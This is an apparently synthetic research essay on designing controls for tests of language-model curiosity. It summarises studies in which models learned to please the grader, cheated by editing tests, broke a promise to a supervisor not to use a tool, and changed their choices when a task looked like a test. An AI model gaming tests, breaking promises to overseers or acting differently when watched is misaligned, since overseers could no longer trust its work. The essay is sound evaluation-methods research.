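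A validation study that excluded weak explorers would also overstate the test's sensitivity. *Semantic Bandits* excluded models with 8 billion parameters because they did not explore enough, but that is reasonable in a study of what biases exploration.

Testing agents with a range of curiosity weights gives a detection limit in points, but a point may matter much more or much less to a language model than to the agents. The experimenter can estimate how much it matters to the model by including choices in which neither option is informative and one gives slightly more points. Suppose a model always takes the larger reward, even when the difference is a hundredth of a point, because it treats "score points" as an order. It will then never give up points for information, so the test can detect any curiosity it has only when both options give the same number of points.

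### Fixed weights and the definition of curiosity

A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, so new observations change only the model's input text, not the function it computes. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language-model agents therefore explore at random instead of curiously.

The language model's frozen weights are a fairly weak objection to using small agents, because an experimenter can freeze the agents' weights too. A language model can still learn from examples in its context, the text it can currently see, much as the agent in *Never Give Up* used its memory of the current episode. The controls should have a memory about as long as the language model's. In the experiment with rooms and coins, the software kept the last 100 actions and shortened each of the model's replies to 80 characters. A model that loses its record of earlier rounds may keep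 buying information because it cannot see that the information never helped, and a control with a longer memory would not reveal this problem.

Amayuelas and colleagues define curiosity by its mechanism. On their definition, a curious system must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes during the task, choose actions because it expects them to improve its predictions, and retain what it learned after the observations have left its context. They accept that learning from context may meet the first two requirements, but argue that it does not meet the last two by itself. A model that bought information on every round of a paid-information test could therefore still fail to qualify as curious.

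A lottery-based test may also miss curious agents. An agent that acts only to improve its predictions would stop buying once it knew the odds, as would the agents rewarded for learning how the world works. The main positive control proposed earlier would keep buying but arguably isn't curious in this sense. To test for the kind of curiosity that Amayuelas and colleagues describe, an experimenter should sell something learnable that doesn't affect points, such as the rule behind a changing background pattern. The experimenter could then check whether the subject gets better at predicting patterns it has not seen, and whether the improvement lasts after its context is cleared.

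Borah and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach and count only visible question-asking. In one of their four collections of conversations, people wrote the replies in the role of an assistant, and the researchers apply the same categories to those replies as to a model's. This makes curiosity easy to measure but doesn't show why the subject asked. A paid-information test falls between the two. It relies on behaviour, but uses prices and uninformative alternatives to rule out other motives.

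Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, defend this kind of experiment by arguing that different processes can lead to the same outcome, and that changing the environment can reveal which one is at work. This works only if the processes respond differently to the change. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on the behavioural tests they propose for systems whose workings are hidden. Passing shows that a system behaves as their definition requires, but not how it does so.

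Some language-model systems have a curiosity signal that experimenters can inspect. Amayuelas and colleagues describe WorldLLM, which keeps plain-language hypotheses about how its environment responds and chooses actions based on signals such as its prediction error. Such a system could serve as a control that is more like an ordinary language model than a small agent is. It would still need to qualify as a control for the particular test, because an agent that seeks out prediction errors may prefer random pictures to useful cues.

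### What a pass or a failure is worth

Small agents can check a curiosity test's choice design and analysis, but not the wording that presents the choices to a language model. The design sets the odds, the delays and how much reward must be given up for information. The analysis turns the choices made into a verdict.

Many failures on small agents should therefore carry over to language models. If an analysis cannot find a link between price and information in 200 choices by an agent known to have one, it will not find the same pattern in 200 choices by a language model, because it uses only the choices. Similarly, if a negative control, such as an agent that enjoys looking forward to prizes, makes the same choices as a curious agent, no analysis of those choices could distinguish two language models with those motives. Even if a test succeeds on small agents, its wording and whatever a language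 model might read into it remain untested.

A hypothetical example shows that a test's failure on a small agent can be much stronger evidence than its success. Suppose a new test has a 50% chance of working on language models. If it works on them, it will detect curiosity in a qualified small agent 95% of the time. If it does not, it will still do so 70% of the time, because faults such as suggestive wording have no effect on an agent that cannot read. Detecting the agent's curiosity then raises the chance that the test works on language models from 50% to 58%, and failing to detect it lowers that chance to 14%.

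Running the test on more agents of the same kind would not help much. If 70% of the tests that don't work on language models would still detect curiosity in every small agent, no number of successes on small agents could raise the chance that the test works on language models above 59%.

A failure counts this heavily only if the agent was qualified. Suppose its bonus was as likely as not to have faded before the test, in which case a negative result would be correct. Failure would then lower the chance only from 50% to 45%. The count-based agents that Viteri and colleagues describe would also be unqualified, because they maximise their reward by skipping the informative inspection.

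*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* argues that its measures are more likely to miss a language model's real preference than to report a false one, so positive results deserve more trust than negative ones. This argument assumes that the models' choices reflect preferences and not a tendency to please people. That assumption is one of the main things in doubt in a paid-information test, since agents can give something up for information without being curious, and language models can also imitate curiosity.

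An experimenter whose test has passed on small agents can still learn something when a language model shows no interest in information. If the model understood the offer, reliably chose larger rewards and took free information about half the time over 1,400 rounds, the sample size and the analysis are unlikely to explain the result. The model may lack curiosity about lotteries, have a drive too weak for the test to detect, or be responding to something in the wording. If the model instead gives up reward for information, the experimenter can't tell from the test's success on small agents whether the model wants the information or is playing a character who does.

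## Language models with a planted motive as controls

To check a test's wording, an experimenter needs a language model whose motive is already known. Researchers call this a model organism, meaning a model they deliberately train or prompt to have a particular trait so that they can try out methods on it. One detailed example involves the motive of pleasing the grader rather than curiosity.

### Models that please the grader

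In much of the reinforcement learning used to train language models, an automated grader scores the model's answers. A model may learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, try to separate them by changing what a model believes about the grader and recording whether its behaviour changes to match.

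The researchers change the belief by training the model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. These might report that the grader prefers one Python coding style to another when the choice is a matter of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents never describe AI models following the preference, because the model might simply copy that behaviour. The researchers also keep the preference out of the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a stated preference as a test.

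To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to serve a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. They first instructed the model to serve one authority in tasks where the three favored different actions, and kept the runs in which its final action suited that authority. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning to present the preference as its own, and trained it on the rewritten runs. When asked directly whom they served, the grader, user and leadership models named the right authority 99%, 82% and 94% of the time. In 54 new scenarios of the same kind, they acted for that authority 67%, 72% and 70% of the time.

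The researchers' first measure failed this check. It used documents about a single authority, and the models changed their coding style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The models' written reasoning showed that this happened because, for example, the leadership model read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that OpenAI's leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Without the three models whose motives were known, the researchers might have given an ordinary model documents about the grader, seen a large change and wrongly concluded that it was trying to please the grader.

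The replacement sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list, while users prefer loops. Another copy learns the reverse. The result is the difference between how often the two copies use comprehensions:

gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

On short Python tasks, the gap for the grader-pleasing model was 81 percentage points. The researchers ran four sets of coding tasks and compared each model's target with three other authorities, including EU law. With results averaged over three coding styles, the models favoured the authority they had learned to serve in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The three exceptions came from the user-pleasing model, which slightly favoured the grader on every set except the short Python tasks.

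Højmark and colleagues then tried the measure on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The models had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. These models are useful controls because the people who designed the measure did not design them. But their cheating does not prove that they cared what the grader wanted, since a model can learn to edit tests without caring.

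The researchers also applied the measure to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and was then tempted to use it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after learning the reverse. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

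### Was the model at fault, or the measure?

Højmark and colleagues attribute the three wrong results to the user-pleasing model. They argue that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, so training had to overcome that preference. Earlier versions of the user-pleasing model often reasoned that OpenAI's policies outranked users. The final version was less consistent than the other two models about whom it served. The preference for the grader had shrunk as the researchers made the training longer and more varied.

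Some of these reasons are weaker than they look. The evidence that the original model favoured the grader comes from the same measure, and a measure biased towards the grader would give the same result. The user-pleasing model was the least consistent when asked directly, but it did at least as well as the others in the new scenarios. More training would shrink the tilt whether the fault lay in the model or the measure, because a strong enough motive can outweigh a bias.

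The best evidence for the measure is that training the model to please users moved the result towards users on all four sets of tasks. The measure therefore responds to the motive, but its zero point may still be wrong. Bathroom scales that read two kilograms too high still register a weight gain. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the sets of documents could bias the absolute results, but point out that these differences cannot explain changes between models tested with the same documents.

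To settle the question, the researchers could observe the user-pleasing model on the same coding tasks without planting any beliefs, and instead state in the task files what the grader and the users want, as in the training scenarios. If the model sided with users, the measure would be at fault. If it sided with the grader, its planted motive would not have carried over to these tasks, making it a poor control for them. The researchers could also swap the names in the documents, so that everything written about the grader described users. If this reversed the tilt, the documents would be the cause.

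The study also shows that a motive can interfere with a check of understanding. After training on documents about EU law and leadership, the leadership-pleasing model correctly reported EU law's preference only 27% of the time. When the researchers examined its answers more closely, they found that in 18% of cases it recalled both preferences but gave leadership's. When they left the leadership documents out of training, it answered correctly every time. In a curiosity test, a model that misstates what it must give up for information may likewise have understood the terms, so the experimenter should ask about them again when no information is on offer.

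### Motives planted by a prompt

Højmark and colleagues also tested a method that requires no training. The prompt states that one authority rewards a certain coding style and another rewards the opposite. To check this method, they also planted a motive by prompt, instructing the model to satisfy one authority "at all costs". The test reliably identified which authority the model had been told to satisfy, wherever in the prompt the conflict appeared.

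Without the planted instruction, the same test detected some tendency to please the grader in both the early and the late o3 checkpoints, but it could not rank them. The gap did not grow from the early checkpoint to the late one and often shrank, whereas the document-based measure clearly grew. The researchers suspect that the models were reasoning about the test. In rare cases, a model wrote that the conflict looked like a test and then chose against the grader.

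The prompt-based test may not have ranked the checkpoints wrongly, because nobody knows how much each one sought to please the grader. The late checkpoint was also generally worse at following instructions in prompts, which could have reduced its gap whatever its motive. Still, the test's success with the instructed models did not guarantee that it could compare ordinary ones. An instruction to please someone "at all costs" creates a very strong motive and also tells the model how to resolve the conflict it is about to face.

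### Planting curiosity by instruction or fine-tuning

The simplest way to plant curiosity is to tell a model how much information is worth to it. The prompt might say that each bit it learns is worth 3 points, even though the game will not award them. The model should then give up as many as 3 points to see the result of an even-odds gamble it rejected, which carries one bit, and nothing to see a result it already knows. The experimenter can create versions with strong, weak or no curiosity within minutes by changing the number.

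If the test detects this motive, the model can understand the offer and express a preference through the available choices. But the model may only be doing arithmetic, so a pass is weak evidence that the test can detect a motive the prompt doesn't mention. A failure is more informative, because if a model can apply the stated value correctly in a simple written question but not in the test, the test's wording or layout is probably confusing.

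The second route is to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen examples. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8b on questions that people had posted online and measured, among other things, whether it asked information-seeking questions. Such training teaches a model to ask questions, but not necessarily to give up anything for the answers. A model could learn to end every reply with a question without learning to use the answer.

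The method that Højmark and colleagues used for their three models would be better suited to a test of whether a model gives up reward for information. An experimenter could instruct a model to be curious in many different tasks and keep the runs in which it gave up some reward to resolve an uncertainty. The examples should also include runs in which it declined information that it already had or that required giving up too much reward. Otherwise, it may learn to take all the information it is offered. The experimenter would then remove the instruction, have the model rewrite its reasoning without it, and train on the result. None of the examples should come from the test, because the model could then pass by repeating a familiar answer.

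If the test gives a positive result for this model, it can detect a learned tendency that the prompt doesn't mention. But the model has learned from examples of curious behaviour, much as an ordinary language model learns from the writing of curious people. Someone who thinks imitating curiosity doesn't count would call it a negative control. It can serve as a positive control if what matters is the disposition the model ends up with, provided it passes the same checks as a small agent. Højmark and colleagues warn that their fine-tuning, which used relatively little data, probably taught surface patterns more than deep preferences.

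### What existing curiosity bonuses reward

The third route is to add a bonus during reinforcement learning, as designers do with small agents. Researchers already use bonuses for "curiosity" or exploration to improve language models' reasoning, but these bonuses mostly reward unusual text.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it for answers that it had been unlikely to write. For an answer of T tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model writes one at a time), the bonus is

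r_int = −(1/T) Σ log p(token)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token before writing it. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the bonus is about 0.11, and if every token had a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.69. The bonus improved the model's average score on four sets of mathematics problems from 48.2 to 50.6. It strengthened unusual answers that turned out to be right, and gave confident mistakes less protection from the penalty for being wrong.

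In a paid-information test, this bonus would favour whichever option the model rarely chose. If the model answered with a single token and bought information 10% of the time, it would earn a bonus of 2.30 for buying and 0.11 for declining, so training would make it buy more often. If it bought 90% of the time, training would make it decline more often. The average bonus is highest when the model chooses each option half the time, so a model trained this way might seem to choose carelessly, whatever the information was about.

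Dai and colleagues also limit the bonus in ways that make sense for training but not for a positive control. They cap it at a fraction of the ordinary reward, so it can never make a wrong answer worth more than a right one. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and the cap is a third of a point. An unusual wrong answer then earns at most −0.67 and a dull right one at least 1, so the model never learns to give up a correct answer for novelty. The bonus also fades during training, and the model scored best when the bonus stayed strong early on and then dropped abruptly.

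Their second bonus is closer to curiosity. Several predictors estimate how well an answer will score, and the bonus is how much they disagree. Disagreement indicates that few similar answers have come up in training, and the average bonus falls as more do. But the uncertainty is still about the score of the model's own answer, and the predictors belong to the part of the system that guides training, not the part that writes answers.

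*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts the count-based bonus to reasoning. The "state" is the text so far, and a second copy of the language model estimates how often similar states have occurred. Each time a state occurs, the system assigns it a new list of random values, each +1 or −1, which the second model learns to predict. Its best prediction is their average across visits. After one visit, each average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1, but after n visits the values have partly cancelled out and the expected square is 1/n. The second model can therefore estimate how rare a state is without storing every text it has seen.

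A language model can produce rare text at any time, so it can in effect be its own noisy television. Zhang, Li and colleagues had to filter out bonuses that the model earned by writing meaningless repetition, irrelevant computer code and rare characters. On mathematics problems, their method raised the average share that the model solved at least once in several attempts from 65.8% to 67.4%. Without the filter, the share fell to 63.8%, lower than with no bonus.

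Neither bonus requires the model to learn anything about the world. Zhang, Li and colleagues rely on this in their mathematics. When a model solves a problem without outside tools, the next state is the text so far plus the token it just chose, so there is nothing to learn about how the environment responds. Amayuelas and colleagues similarly criticize *CDE* because its signal comes from the model's own output. Training a model to vary its reasoning might still make it more likely to seek new information, but neither study tests this. For a paid-information test, these models are more useful as negative controls, to check that the test does not count unusual or random choices as curiosity.

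### A bonus for finding things out

A bonus that suits a paid-information test would depend on what the model learns from its environment. On each round of training, the total reward could be

r = points + η × bits revealed

where η is the bonus weight. The experimenter should calculate the bits from the odds, because a bonus based on the model's stated beliefs would let it cheat by claiming to be unsure before every answer. The training should include prices on both sides of η, so that the model learns to give up points for some information and refuse the rest. The bonus weight should stay constant, and training should cover many kinds of game, none of them the one in the test.

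Even this model might buy information only because it has learned that the grader rewards buying it, and not because it wants the information itself. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Højmark and colleagues found that the late o3 checkpoint's behaviour depended more on its beliefs about the grader than the early checkpoint's did.

An adaptation of their method could separate the two motives. After the bonus training, one copy of the model would be trained on documents saying that graders reward information-seeking, and another on documents saying that graders reward saving points. If the model wants information, both copies should give up about the same number of points for it, but if it wants to please the grader, the first copy should give up many more. The experimenter could test this on a model already known to please the grader, which should show that difference if the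 documents change what it believes graders reward.

| How the experimenter plants curiosity | What detection would show | Main doubt about the control |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model can understand the offer and act on a stated value | It may only be following the instruction |
| Fine-tuning on curious behaviour | The test can detect a tendency that the prompt doesn't mention | It may be imitating curious behaviour |
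| Bonus for information during reinforcement learning | The test can detect a tendency that training produced through rewards | It may be seeking the grader's approval |

A model trained with a bonus is the closest counterpart to the small agents, but it is also the most expensive and the hardest to check. The experimenter should therefore start with instructed models, where a confusing prompt can be found before anyone pays for training.

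### From small agents to an unmodified model

The controls work best as a series in which each stage adds one source of uncertainty. The first stage uses the small curious and incurious agents described earlier to find faults in the choices and the analysis before involving a language model.

The second stage puts the same choices into words and gives them to language models with different instructions. Some should be told to value information, each at a different number of points, and others should be told to save points or to do whatever the experimenter seems to want. If the models told to please the experimenter give up as many points for information as the models told to value it, the wording reveals what the experimenter hopes to see.

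The third stage uses models trained to have planted curiosity of several strengths. Before the test, each model has to show its motive in a separate task, as with the small agents. Ideally, one team would train the models and another would run the test without knowing which was which. Højmark and colleagues partly did this by using Redwood Research's models, but they knew which ones had learned to cheat.

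A small agent starts training with no drives, so with a bonus weight of zero it should have no curiosity and can serve as a negative control. An experimenter can't assume the same of a language model, which may already be curious before any bonus is added. The test is supposed to find out whether it is.

Suppose four models start from the same original, and training adds 0, 1, 2 and 4 points per bit to the value they place on information. In the test, they give up at most 1.5, 2.4, 3.6 and 5.5 points for one bit. This amount rises by about one point for each point added, so the test tracks changes in curiosity well. The 1.5 points for the model with nothing added could reflect the original model's curiosity or a bias in the test. The user-pleasing model raised the same problem, because the measure registered the effect of its training but may have had the wrong zero point.

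The experimenter can narrow this down by offering answers that the model already knows. If the first model would also give up 1.2 points for a result it had already seen, only the remaining 0.3 points could reflect a desire to resolve uncertainty. The experimenter could also train versions of the model to refuse useless information and check that they give up no points for it. This would show that the test can detect a lack of interest, but not how interested the original model was.

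The experimenter tests the unmodified model last, with the same prompt, prices and analysis as the planted models. The report should give the most the model will pay for uncertain answers and for answers it already knows, along with the weakest planted drive that the test reliably detected. If the model pays more for uncertain answers, the experimenter can train two copies of it on the opposing documents about what graders reward. If both copies still pay about as much as the original, while a grader-pleasing model sharply changes what it will pay, a desire to please the grader is unlikely to explain the result.
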